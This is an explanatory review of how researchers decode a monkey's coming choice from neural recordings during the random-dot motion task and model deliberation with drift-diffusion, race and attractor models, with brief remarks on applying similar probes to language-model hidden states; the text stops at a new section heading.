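# Decoding deliberation from neural populations before a choice, and what carries over to artificial neural networks

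## The tasks, the recordings and the basic terms

Decoding a decision means estimating, from recorded neural activity, which option a subject will choose before the subject acts. Much of the research uses macaque monkeys that judge a noisy moving image, because a hard judgement can take more than half a second, and experimenters can record brain activity while the monkey decides. Researchers have since applied similar methods to artificial neural networks, including language models that write out reasoning before they answer. In both cases, researchers fit a simple function that turns the activity of many neurons or artificial units into an estimate of the coming choice, and then have to work out what the estimate means.

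The work grew out of psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Vernon Mountcastle trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations on a fingertip was faster, and hoped to explain their choices by the firing of their neurons. He found no neurons that retained information about the first vibration until the second arrived, so he could not observe the comparison. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021) describes how William Newsome, inspired by Mountcastle, avoided this problem with a visual task that has only one stimulus and so needs no memory of an earlier one.

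### The random-dot task

The monkey fixes its gaze on a point while dots flicker inside a circular window. Some of them move together in one of two opposite directions, say left or right, and the rest jump about at random. The monkey reports the direction it saw and gets a sip of liquid if it is correct.

The difficulty of the task depends on motion coherence, the percentage of dots that move in the same direction. The experimenter controls it by setting a probability, which in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* is the chance that a dot reappears 40 milliseconds later displaced in the direction of motion rather than at a random spot. That paper used levels of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2 per cent. A single dot rarely makes two such steps in a row, so the monkey cannot follow one dot and has to combine information across the window and over time. Humans and monkeys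 do about equally well, with near-perfect scores on strong motion and more errors as coherence falls.

At 0 per cent there is no right answer, and the experimenter rewards a random half of the trials. The monkey still chooses left or right, and its choice depends on chance fluctuations in the dots and in its own neurons. These trials are valuable for decoding because the choice can't be predicted from the experimenter's settings, so a decoder that predicts it must be using other information.

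In many experiments the monkey answers with a rapid eye movement, called a saccade, to one of two targets. In others it reaches for a target with its hand. A more important difference is whether the monkey or the experimenter controls the timing. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) describe both versions in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*. In the reaction-time version the monkey answers when it is ready, so each trial yields both a choice and a reaction time. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, report a median reaction time of more than 600 milliseconds at 0 per cent coherence. In the fixed-duration version the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on, usually one or two seconds, and often adds a delay before the monkey may respond. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*,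 showed the dots for two seconds and then made the monkey wait between half a second and a second, until the fixation point vanished.

The delay separates the neural response to the dots from the activity that drives the eyes, but it also hides when the monkey decided. *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions* (Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen, 2008) found that monkeys often decided while the dots were still moving, contrary to the usual assumption that subjects weigh evidence until the stimulus ends. The experimenters varied the viewing time unpredictably between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds. The monkeys' sensitivity improved at the rate expected from perfect accumulation for about 420 milliseconds, and more slowly after that. A leak, in which old evidence fades from memory, could explain the slowing, but it should also make late evidence count more than early evidence. When the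 experimenters added weak 200-millisecond pulses of motion, later pulses instead had less effect on the choice.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) uses a newer design in which the monkey reports the end of its decision separately from its choice. The monkey first looked at a neutral target, which switched the dots off but did not indicate their direction. It chose between the two direction targets only after several more eye movements.

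### From seeing to acting

Three brain areas come up repeatedly. The middle temporal area (MT) handles visual motion, and almost all its neurons are direction selective: some fire most for rightward motion, others for leftward. The difference in firing between the two groups measures the evidence on the screen from moment to moment, but it does not persist, because MT firing fluctuates with each passing dot.

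The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) receives direct input from visual area MT and sends output to the frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus, which help to launch saccades. A typical LIP neuron in these studies fires when the monkey plans to look at a particular region of the visual scene, called the neuron's response field. It can keep firing for seconds after the target has disappeared. If one answer target lies in the response field, the neuron's firing tends to rise as evidence for that answer increases and to fall as evidence for the other answer increases.

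When the monkey answers by hand, the matching signals appear in areas that plan reaches, chiefly the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd). Experimenters often record PMd together with the neighbouring primary motor cortex. Signals pass roughly from MT, which supplies evidence, to LIP or PMd, where a leaning towards one action builds up, and then to the structures that move the eye or arm. This is a simplification, because LIP also contains some direction-selective neurons, and several other parietal and frontal areas carry decision-related activity.

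### Why one neuron is not enough

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Cortical neurons have an underlying firing rate, but the timing of individual spikes looks random. Researchers usually approximate this spiking as a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean.

Suppose a neuron fires at 30 spikes per second when the monkey leans toward choosing right and at 20 when it leans toward choosing left. In a tenth of a second, the expected counts are three and two. An observer who counts two spikes learns little, because that count occurs in about 22 per cent of windows at the higher rate and 27 per cent at the lower. A longer window helps. Shadlen and Newsome found some LIP neurons so reliable that an experimenter listening to one over a loudspeaker could generally guess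 the choice. But a window of a second or more blurs the course of a decision that may last less than a second.

For decades, researchers dealt with random variation in spiking by recording one neuron over many trials and averaging. This also removes anything else that differs from trial to trial. If a monkey leans left and then switches to right on one trial, and does the reverse on another, the average shows neither reversal. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) explained that they read brain states on single trials because the events lost in the average may be the most informative.

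The alternative is to average over neurons. A hundred independent copies of the neuron above would produce about 300 spikes in a tenth of a second for one leaning and 200 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 14 to 17. Averaging real neurons removes less of the noise, because they share some of their fluctuations. Steinemann and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.067 among LIP neurons associated with the same target. If all of that correlation came from shared noise, averaging a hundred neurons would leave nearly 8 per cent of a single neuron's variance, compared with 1 per cent for independent neurons.

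Recording many neurons at once required new hardware. A Utah array is a small grid of electrodes that a surgeon implants in the surface of the brain. *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) used two of these arrays, with 192 channels in all, over PMd and primary motor cortex. The arrays record at a fixed depth near the surface and cannot be moved after implantation. That makes LIP hard to reach, because it lies inside a fold of the cortex. LIP neurons that share a response field are also not grouped together, so an experimenter cannot aim at a cluster of them.

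Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles lined with recording sites, largely solved both problems. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built for monkeys, with a 45-millimetre shank and 4,416 sites. The experimenter can record from about 384 sites at a time, in any combination the wiring allows. In LIP, the probe picks up about 50 to 250 neurons at once, and 10 to 35 of them have response fields over the same answer target, which is a small number but enough to follow a single decision as it forms.

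### Deliberation, commitment and the decision variable

Deliberation is the period in which a subject is weighing options and its leaning can still change. Commitment is the point after which further evidence no longer changes the choice. Some authors use "commitment" more loosely, and the textbook chapter calls a decision a provisional commitment. The strict sense can be tested. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) had rats listen to clicks from the left and right and turn to the side with more. They estimated a moment of commitment on each trial from the neural recordings, then checked it against behaviour and found that only clicks before that moment influenced the choice. The moment varied widely between trials and was not locked to the start of the sound or to the response.

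A decision variable (DV) is a number that measures how far a decision leans towards one option as it changes over time. In a mathematical model, such as the drift-diffusion model, the DV is the evidence accumulated so far. In a recording, it is the output of a decoder and includes every signal in the recorded activity that helps to predict the choice, whether or not that signal is accumulated evidence. Peixoto and colleagues make this point about their own DV and call it only a proxy for the state of the decision in the brain.

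### A decoder with three neurons

The decoders in most of these studies are weighted sums. Take three neurons and count their spikes in a short window. Multiply each count by a weight, positive if the neuron fires more before rightward choices and negative if it fires more before leftward ones, and add up the results. The numbers here are invented:

| Neuron | Weight | Count at 300 ms | Product | Count at 400 ms | Product |
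|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 6 | +3.0 | 4 | +2.0 |
| B | +0.4 | 4 | +1.6 | 3 | +1.2 |
| C | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 5 | −4.0 |
| Sum (DV) | | | +3.0 | | −0.8 |

The sum is in units of log odds. If p is the probability of a rightward choice, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the DV is the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−DV)).

A DV of 0 means a 50 per cent probability of a rightward choice, and each increase of one unit multiplies the odds of that choice by e, about 2.72. A DV of 3 therefore gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3)), about 95 per cent. If the DV drops to −0.8 a tenth of a second later, the probability of "right" falls to 31 per cent, so the decoded leaning has reversed.

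The weights come from logistic regression. The researcher takes trials whose choices are known and finds the weights that make those choices most probable, usually together with a constant that accounts for any overall preference for one side (zero in the example). The researcher then tests how well the decoder predicts choices on trials not used for fitting. Peixoto and colleagues applied this method to 192 channels, first rescaling each channel's count by its usual mean and spread, and updated the DV every 10 milliseconds. The full set of weights is the coding direction. If each neuron is one axis of a space, the activity at any moment is a point in that space, and the DV measures how far the point lies along the coding direction.

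To combine independent clues, one multiplies the odds by each clue's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if one answer is true divided by its probability if the other is. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this multiplication into addition. The brain may do something similar. The textbook chapter describes an experiment in which monkeys saw four shapes one after another, each a more or less reliable hint that the reward was at a red or a green target. With each shape, the firing of LIP neurons rose or fell in proportion to the logarithm of the shape's likelihood ratio.

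These log odds concern where the reward is, whereas a decoder's log odds concern what the monkey will choose. They differ whenever the monkey is wrong, and a decoder can predict a mistaken choice with high confidence.

### The same terms in artificial networks

Each layer of an artificial neural network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its text one token at a time. The hidden state is the list of numbers computed at one layer for one token. In a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier state back into itself, it is the list computed at one time step. Chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as reasoning before its answer. A probe, the counterpart of a decoder, is a simple function trained to estimate a variable, such as the coming answer, from hidden states.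 The three-neuron formula has the same form for a probe, with entries of the hidden state in place of the spike counts. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network exactly, which they cannot do with electrodes in a brain.

### Predicting, tracking and causing

A decoder might use recorded neural activity to predict a monkey's choice correctly on 90 per cent of held-out trials without revealing anything about how the monkey weighs evidence. If the monkey tends to choose the right-hand target, its neural activity may reflect that habit before any dots appear. Late in the trial, the monkey may already have decided, and the decoder may be detecting preparation for the movement.

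To claim that the signal tracks the deliberation, one needs to show that it builds up faster when the motion is stronger. Among trials with the same coherence, it should also account for differences in both choice and reaction time, and do so better as time passes. Steinemann and colleagues add that if the signal is a running total, a later value should already contain the information in an earlier one, making the earlier one largely redundant. A fixed bias or a movement plan that appears all at once would fail at least one of these tests.

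Even a signal that passes all these tests might be a copy. Another area could compute the decision and send the result to the recorded neurons, which would then track the decision perfectly without affecting it. Showing that a signal causes the choice therefore requires intervention. Newsome and colleagues passed weak currents into clusters of MT neurons with the same preferred direction, and the monkeys chose that direction more often, especially when the motion was weak. The current produced no response when there were no dots on the screen, so it acted as a little extra evidence rather than a command to move. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, found that current in LIP also shifts choices. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, concluded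 that the superior colliculus plays a causal part in ending the decision, although its average activity resembled that of LIP.

Interventions can mislead in both directions. An electrode reaches only a few hundred of the neurons that contribute, so if Newsome had used only easy trials, he would have seen no effect and might have concluded that MT plays no part. A positive result can mislead because current excites the cells near the electrode's tip, whatever their weights in the decoder. It can show that an area matters to the choice, but not that the decoded quantity does.

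## Mathematical models of deliberation

Judging whether a decoded signal tracks deliberation requires an account of what deliberation should look like. The usual accounts are mathematical models in which evidence builds up until there is enough for a choice. They grew out of the statistical problem of deciding between two hypotheses with a given accuracy, using as few observations as possible.

### Wald's sequential test

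Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test for choosing between two hypotheses that George Barnard developed independently at about the same time. After each observation, the test adds the logarithm of that observation's likelihood ratio to a running total. It stops as soon as the total reaches an upper or lower bound and accepts the hypothesis assigned to that bound.

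Suppose a motion-sensitive neuron fires at 30 spikes per second for rightward motion and 20 for leftward, and an observer counts its spikes in successive windows of a tenth of a second. If spiking is Poisson, a count of n adds n ln(3/2) − 1, or about 0.41n − 1, to the log odds that the motion is rightward. Two spikes therefore add −0.19, slightly favouring left, and five add +1.03. An observer who starts from even odds and accepts a 5 per cent error rate should stop when the log odds reach ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, in either direction. Ignoring the small amount by which the last count overshoots the bound, this takes an average of about 12 windows for rightward motion and 14 for leftward. An observer who had to fix the number of windows in advance would need about 27, because they couldn't stop early on trials where the first counts were clear.

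Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, explains that when the decision-maker does not control the amount of evidence, the best rule is to keep the same running total and choose according to its sign when the evidence ends. The same running total is therefore ideal for both the reaction-time and the fixed-duration versions of the dot task.

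### The drift-diffusion model

If the observations become ever smaller and more frequent, the total changes continuously. The drift-diffusion model describes its movement as

dx = v dt + s dW.

Here x is the accumulated evidence, v is the drift rate (the average change in x per second) and s is the strength of the noise. At each instant, dW is a new random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. The decision starts with x at 0 and ends when x reaches +a (say, right) or −a (left). Without bounds, x would have a mean of vt and a standard deviation of s√t after t seconds, so the signal-to-noise ratio would grow in proportion to the square root of time.

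The model's accuracy follows from Wald's test. If the drift is v for rightward motion and −v for leftward, then a total of x corresponds to log odds of 2vx/s² in favour of right. Every decision ends at a distance a from the start, so

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²)).

The mean decision time takes one more step. The total gains v per second on average, so its average final value is v times the mean decision time. That final value is a on correct trials and −a on errors, which averages to a tanh(va/s²). Dividing by v gives

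mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

As v approaches 0, the mean decision time approaches a²/s². In this example, s = 1, a = 1 and the drift rate v is 13 times the coherence (written as a fraction). At 3.2 per cent coherence, v is 0.416, accuracy is about 70 per cent and the mean decision time is 0.95 seconds. At 12.8 per cent coherence, v is 1.664, accuracy is about 97 per cent and the mean decision time is 0.56 seconds. The table also shows results with the bound raised to 1.5.

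| Coherence | Accuracy, a = 1 | Mean decision time, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 1.5 | Mean decision time, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 s | 50% | 2.25 s |
| 3.2% | 70% | 0.95 s | 78% | 2.00 s |
| 12.8% | 97% | 0.56 s | 99% | 0.89 s |
| 51.2% | 100% | 0.15 s | 100% | 0.23 s |

A higher bound gives the noise more time to average out, so decisions become more accurate and slower. The model explains the effect of telling people to be quick or careful as a change in the bound, with the evidence unchanged. Bogacz and colleagues proved that a single bound maximises the number of correct answers per unit of time. Suppose everything other than deciding, including the wait for the next trial, takes two seconds. At 12.8 per cent coherence, the best bound is then near 0.7, which yields 0.39 rewards per second, while a bound of 1.5 yields 0.34. At 3.2 per cent, the best bound is only about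 0.4, because extra time adds little accuracy.

A measured reaction time also includes non-decision time, which is the time the signal takes to reach the decision circuit plus the time needed to start the movement. Steinemann and colleagues estimated it at 0.32 seconds for one monkey and 0.29 for the other. Adding 0.32 seconds to the mean decision time in the example gives a mean reaction time of 0.88 seconds at 12.8 per cent coherence. The example resembles their fit for the first monkey, which had a drift rate of 13.4 times the coherence and a bound of 1.03, although their model also contained an urgency term that shortened slow decisions.

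The log odds that correspond to a given total x depend on the drift rate. A total of 1 corresponds to log odds of 0.83 at 3.2 per cent coherence and 3.3 at 12.8 per cent. A monkey that does not know the motion strength therefore cannot work out its chance of being right from x alone. For the same reason, a decoder's output in log odds need not be proportional to accumulated evidence.

The model predicts whole distributions of decision times, including the long tail of slow responses that experiments usually find. In its simplest form it also predicts that errors take as long on average as correct choices at the same coherence, but the monkeys' errors were slower. One way to explain this is to let the drift rate vary between trials of the same kind, as the full version of the model does. Errors are then slower on average because most of them come from trials with a low drift rate, which are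 also slow.

### Races between accumulators

A race model gives each option its own running total, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. In an independent race, the noise in one total is unrelated to the noise in the other. Such a race extends easily to three or more options, whereas a single total with two bounds can represent only two. It also predicts that adding equal evidence for both sides speeds up the decision, because both totals rise faster. A drift-diffusion model that accumulates only the difference in evidence predicts no change in decision time, unless the added evidence also alters the noise.

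In the dot task, a chance burst of rightward motion is also evidence against left, so the two streams of evidence are unlikely to be independent, and modellers give them a negative correlation. At a correlation of −1, with equal and opposite drifts, the totals are mirror images and the race is identical to drift-diffusion. Steinemann and colleagues used −0.71, which lets the losing total vary partly independently of the winning one. When the winner reaches its bound, the loser may be close behind or far below. A single total always ends at one of two values, so it can't show how close the losing option came. LIP activity in their recordings fitted the race model. Firing hardly depended on coherence just before a saccade to the target that the recorded neurons represented, but it still did before a saccade to the other target.

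The totals can also interact. In the leaky competing accumulator, which Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed in 2001, each total loses a fraction k of itself per second and the other total pushes it down with strength w:

dx₁ = (I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂) dt + s dW₁

dx₂ = (I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁) dt + s dW₂

I₁ and I₂ are the inputs. Subtracting the second line from the first shows how the difference x = x₁ − x₂ behaves:

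dx = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)x] dt + noise.

If leak and inhibition balance, the middle term vanishes and the difference follows a drift-diffusion process. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades and late evidence counts most, whereas if inhibition is stronger, any lead grows and early evidence counts most. Bogacz and colleagues showed that five of the six models they analysed reduce to drift-diffusion for suitable parameter values, and that the models perform best at those values. An independent race does not reduce to drift-diffusion because it never computes a difference.

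The balance is hard to infer only from when evidence most influences the choice. *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* points out that subjects give most weight to early evidence in some tasks, to late evidence in others, and sometimes weigh it evenly. A preference for early evidence could result from strong inhibition or from perfect accumulation to a bound, since evidence shown after the bound is reached can't affect the choice. Both explanations fit the weaker effect of late motion pulses that Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen found in monkeys.

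Another kind of race model concerns whether to act at all. In a stop-signal task, the subject prepares a response and on some trials receives a late instruction to withhold it. Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed in 1984 that a "go" process and a "stop" process run independently, and that the subject responds if the go process finishes first. The stop process produces no visible response, but its duration can be estimated from the model. Suppose a subject fails to stop on 40 per cent of trials when the signal comes 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, and 40 per cent of the subject's ordinary reaction times are shorter than 420 milliseconds. If the stop process takes the same time on every trial, it must finish 420 milliseconds after the stimulus and so take 220 milliseconds. The model also predicts that responses made despite the stop signal will be faster on average than ordinary ones,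 since only the faster go processes finish before the stop process. These models therefore treat choosing a direction and cancelling a movement as separate processes, so a subject that has settled on "right" may still be able to keep its hand in place.

### Urgency and falling bounds

With a fixed bound, a decision based on weak evidence can take a long time. In the example above, decisions at 0 per cent coherence take one second on average, but about one in ten lasts more than two seconds. Urgency is a push towards deciding that grows with time regardless of the evidence. The simplest version adds the same rising amount to both totals in a race. If the bound is a and urgency has contributed u(t), a total needs only a − u(t) of actual evidence to finish, so urgency has the same effect on behaviour as a falling bound. In the fits by Steinemann and colleagues, urgency rose by 0.42 per second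 in one monkey, so the evidence required fell from 1.03 at the start to 0.61 after a second. In the other monkey it fell from 1.76 to 0.40.

When the motion strength and the bound are constant, slow and fast decisions are equally accurate, because both end with the same amount of evidence. If the bound falls over time, slower decisions end with less evidence and are less accurate. The accuracy of decisions made at time t is then 1/(1 + exp(−2va(t)/s²)). At 12.8 per cent coherence, accuracy falls from 97 to 88 per cent as the bound drops from 1 to 0.6. Errors therefore tend to be slower than correct decisions, even if the drift rate does not vary between trials.

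Lowering the bound over time makes sense when easy and hard trials are mixed, because a trial that has already run long is probably hard, and the reward calculation above showed that the bound should be low on hard trials. Huang and Rao (2013), in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain*, regarded collapsing bounds as an ad hoc addition to drift-diffusion. They replaced them with a model that infers both the direction and the strength of the motion, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Similar reasoning applies to choices between goods, for which Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, derived bounds that fall over time as part of the best policy.

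Subjects may not use a falling bound, even if it would be useful. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications on decisions in traffic, such as when to brake or cross a road, and found that falling bounds improved the fit in some but not others. It is hard to distinguish a falling bound from variable drift by fitting models to behaviour, but experiments that follow a decoded DV in real time can test for a falling bound more directly.

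Urgency can also multiply the evidence instead of adding to it. In the urgency-gating model of Paul Cisek and colleagues, the brain hardly accumulates evidence and instead multiplies the latest evidence by a growing factor until the product crosses a threshold. When the evidence changes during a trial, this model predicts that the choice will follow the most recent evidence, whereas perfect accumulation predicts that it will depend on the total.

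### Attractor models

Drift-diffusion describes what a decision circuit might compute, but not how neurons could compute it. The main difficulty is that a decision may take a second, while synaptic currents fade within a few milliseconds to about a tenth of a second. Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, simulated a network of spiking neurons that solves this problem. One group of neurons receives the evidence for right and another the evidence for left. Neurons within a group excite each other strongly, and both groups drive a shared pool of inhibitory neurons that suppresses them both.

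The mutual excitation replaces activity as it fades. If a synaptic current decays with a time constant τ and the network's feedback restores a fraction w of it, the effective time constant is τ/(1 − w). When τ is 100 milliseconds and w is 0.95, the network has a memory of two seconds. The slow current comes from NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor. When Wang gave the connections within the network only the faster AMPA receptors, the network could accumulate evidence for at most tens of milliseconds and jumped to a choice almost as soon as the stimulus began. Too much feedback also impaired the network, as a small increase in connection strength halved the integration time and cut accuracy at 6.4 per cent coherence from 72 to 60 per cent.

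The network has one attractor for each option, a stable state in which the group for that option fires at about 20 spikes per second and the other group at about 3. The evidence pushes the network towards one of these states, and the feedback then drives it the rest of the way. The winning group stays active after the stimulus disappears, so the same circuit makes the choice and stores it through a delay. In the drift-diffusion model, the process ends when it reaches a bound, and the modeller has to add a separate memory.

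The two models also respond differently when the evidence reverses. Wang presented the network with motion at 6.4 per cent coherence and then switched its direction. Without a switch, the network chose the first direction on 72 per cent of trials. With a switch at the start, it chose that direction on 28 per cent, and the figure rose steadily as the switch came later. After about 700 milliseconds the switch made almost no difference, because the network had usually settled. Yet new evidence at a coherence above 70 to 80 per cent could still overturn the choice one second into the trial, with the activity of the two groups crossing over slowly. In a drift-diffusion model whose bounds end the decision, no later evidence can overturn the choice. Whether an attractor network is committed therefore depends on how strong the later evidence is, and an experimenter who tests for commitment with weak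 pulses may place it too early.

In *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), Wong and Wang reduced the simulation from 2,000 neurons to two equations, one for each group. This let them draw the network's state as a point in a plane and map where it would go from every position. Before the stimulus, the point rests in a stable state of low activity. The stimulus removes that state and leaves two attractors with an unstable balance point, called a saddle, between them. A line through the saddle divides the plane, and without noise, the network ends in the attractor on the side where it started.

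Evidence for a rightward choice shifts the line so that the network starts on the side that leads to that choice, and it can choose correctly without crossing. It makes an error only if noise carries it across the line, and on the way it tends to pass close to the saddle, where it moves very slowly. Errors are therefore slower than correct choices, even though the drift does not vary between trials and the bound does not fall. Above a coherence of about 70 per cent, the attractor for the wrong choice disappears and the network cannot make an error.

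The decision can be pictured as a ball rolling into one of two valleys, and researchers have since fitted landscapes of this kind to activity in premotor cortex. Wong and Wang cautioned that a one-dimensional landscape leaves out part of the process. When the motion is weak, both groups of neurons first raise their firing together for some hundreds of milliseconds, and only then does one group begin to fire more than the other. Drift-diffusion describes only the difference between the groups, which stays near zero during the first phase. A decoder trained only to tell right from left would also miss this phase, although the network is already moving toward a decision.

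### What a fit to behaviour can predict

Researchers usually fit these models to choices and reaction times alone, by finding the drift rates, bound and non-decision time that make the observed data most probable. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, describe the standard drift-diffusion assumptions that each condition contributes tens to hundreds of trials with the same parameters and that no trial influences another. A model that fits well can then predict data that were not used to fit it. Because the same drift rate and bound appear in both formulas above, a researcher can estimate them from mean reaction times and predict the accuracy at each coherence. Many researchers do not run this kind of test. Bontje and colleagues found that most of the traffic models had not been tested on any data beyond those used to fit them.

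A fitted model predicts a distribution over many trials. In the worked example, decision times at 12.8 per cent coherence have a mean of 0.56 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.39 seconds. At 0 per cent coherence, the mean is 1 second, the standard deviation is 0.82 seconds, and the chance of correctly predicting the next choice is exactly one half. Better data would not narrow this spread, because the model includes the noise that causes it.

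Knowing how a trial ended does not reveal its course. At 0 per cent coherence, on a third of the trials that end at the bound for right, the total had earlier been at least halfway to the bound for left. At 12.8 per cent coherence, it had been at least halfway to the wrong bound on 15 per cent of correct trials. The equation predicts how common these reversals are, but identifying the trials that contained them requires a measurement made during the decision, because the choice and reaction time do not show them.

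### Waiting for one strong sample

A good fit may not even show that the subject accumulated evidence. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) compared integration with two strategies in which the subject keeps no running total. In extrema detection, the subject examines brief samples one at a time, forgets each immediately, and answers when a single sample exceeds a threshold. In the snapshot strategy, the subject answers based on one sample taken at a random moment.

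Suppose an observer takes a sample every 10 milliseconds and waits for one that lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero. The average sample is 0.045 standard deviations per percentage point of coherence. The table compares this observer with the drift-diffusion example (a = 1) to show how closely extrema detection can resemble integration. The non-decision time is 0.32 seconds for integration and 0.42 seconds for extrema detection.

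| Coherence | Accuracy, integration | Mean reaction time, integration | Accuracy, extrema detection | Mean reaction time, extrema detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.32 s | 50% | 1.42 s |
| 3.2% | 70% | 1.27 s | 70% | 1.35 s |
| 12.8% | 97% | 0.88 s | 97% | 0.85 s |
| 51.2% | 100% | 0.47 s | 100% | 0.45 s |

The match depends on two quantities that experimenters rarely measure. Extrema detection discards most of the evidence, so it needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio, about three and a half times as high in this case. It also produces faster decisions when the motion is strong, so it needs a longer non-decision time to compensate. Both are free parameters in an ordinary fit. Stine and colleagues found that the non-decision times implied by the two strategies typically differ by only 50 to 150 milliseconds.

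Other signs of integration proved equally ambiguous. Subjects who do better when they see the dots for longer may be averaging out noise, or they may be waiting for an extreme sample and guessing when none arrives, in which case a longer display means fewer guesses. If brief pulses of motion affect the choice equally at any point in the display, the subject may be weighing all of it, or may be relying on a snapshot taken at a random moment, which produces the same pattern when averaged over trials.

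More data help distinguish the two models, but the amount required is large. Stine and colleagues simulated reaction-time experiments with a known strategy and compared the models using a standard goodness-of-fit score. With 120 trials per data set, the score did not strongly support either model in 181 of 200 data sets. With 1,200 trials, that number fell to 63. With 12,000 trials, the score strongly supported the true model in all but one data set.

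A better experiment can do more to distinguish between models than extra trials can. Stine and colleagues had six people judge moving dots, sometimes in their own time and sometimes for durations that the experimenters set. The signal-to-noise ratio should be the same in both versions, so a correct model should explain both with one value. In another block, all the dots moved together and the subjects answered as fast as they could, so their response times were almost entirely non-decision time. With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every subject. Perfect integration explained the data from three subjects well. A leaky version, in which evidence faded with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, fit the data from two others, and none of the models explained the sixth subject's data.

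*Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* offers another way to separate the strategies. It uses experiments that control the moment-to-moment fluctuations of the stimulus, so that an analyst can relate each choice to the evidence the subject saw.

If a monkey waits for one strong sample, it keeps no running total of the evidence, and the neural signal for its choice should appear abruptly, at a time that varies from trial to trial. Averaging over trials would make these abrupt changes look like a gradual rise.

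## Recordings from single neurons, and the dispute over ramps and steps

The first evidence for a running total in LIP came from averages of this kind, with neurons recorded one at a time. The recordings showed which neurons predict a choice and how early, but not whether a neuron's firing rate climbs gradually on a single trial. That question became a public dispute in 2015.

### Ramps in area LIP

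Shadlen and Newsome (1996) searched for LIP neurons that kept firing while a monkey remembered where it would soon look. For each neuron, they placed one answer target inside the response field and the other well outside it. They selected 47 neurons with some activity that predicted the monkey's choice, and calculated how well an ideal observer could guess that choice from an average neuron's spikes in a 250-millisecond window. With stronger motion, the guesses improved sooner and ended up more accurate.

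The firing predicted the choice even at 0 per cent coherence, when the dots gave no direction, so the neurons were not merely responding to the dots. If they were merely preparing the eye movement, they should have fired equally before every saccade to the same target. Shadlen and Newsome tested this with 1,239 correct trials and 587 errors at 6.4 per cent coherence. The firing predicted the choice in both groups, but less well on errors, although the eye movements were the same.

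Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, extended the sample to 104 neurons in two monkeys. On average, firing began to rise or fall with the coming choice about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Coherence had a small effect. In the second half-second of viewing, firing before choices of the target in the response field was 2.7 spikes per second higher for the strongest motion than for the weakest, and firing before choices of the other target was 4.2 spikes per second lower. Shadlen and Newsome also had eye-movement records for 45 neurons, and coherence still affected firing after they accounted for differences in the saccades' timing, speed, size and accuracy.

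These monkeys had to wait for a signal before answering, so nobody knew when they had decided. In 2002, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen removed this uncertainty by recording from 54 LIP neurons while two monkeys answered whenever they were ready. *BioE332 Lecture 2* (Boahen, 2013) reproduces the monkeys' reaction times. For choices of the target in the response field, the mean fell from 824 milliseconds at 0 per cent coherence to 409 at 51.2 per cent.

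Before these choices, the average firing rate rose like a ramp. It increased by 21.5 spikes per second each second at 0 per cent coherence, and by 88.8 at 51.2 per cent. At every coherence, the rate reached about 69 spikes per second roughly 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved, as if the decision ended when the total reached a bound. Before choices of the other target, firing declined and did not reach a common level.

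Among trials with the same coherence, the slope was also steeper when reactions were faster. At 6.4 per cent coherence, firing rose by 53 spikes per second, per second, on the faster half of trials and by 34 on the slower half. Roitman and Shadlen then fitted a straight line to the firing on each trial and again found shallower slopes on slower trials, but the relationship was weak. The line measured only how much the firing had changed, so an abrupt jump would also have produced a positive slope.

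They did have one argument against abrupt jumps. On trials with reaction times between 700 and 1,000 milliseconds, average firing was already changing between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. This early change would not appear if a neuron stayed at a neutral rate and jumped only when the monkey decided, but it would appear if the neuron jumped at a random moment during deliberation.

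### Choice probability in area MT

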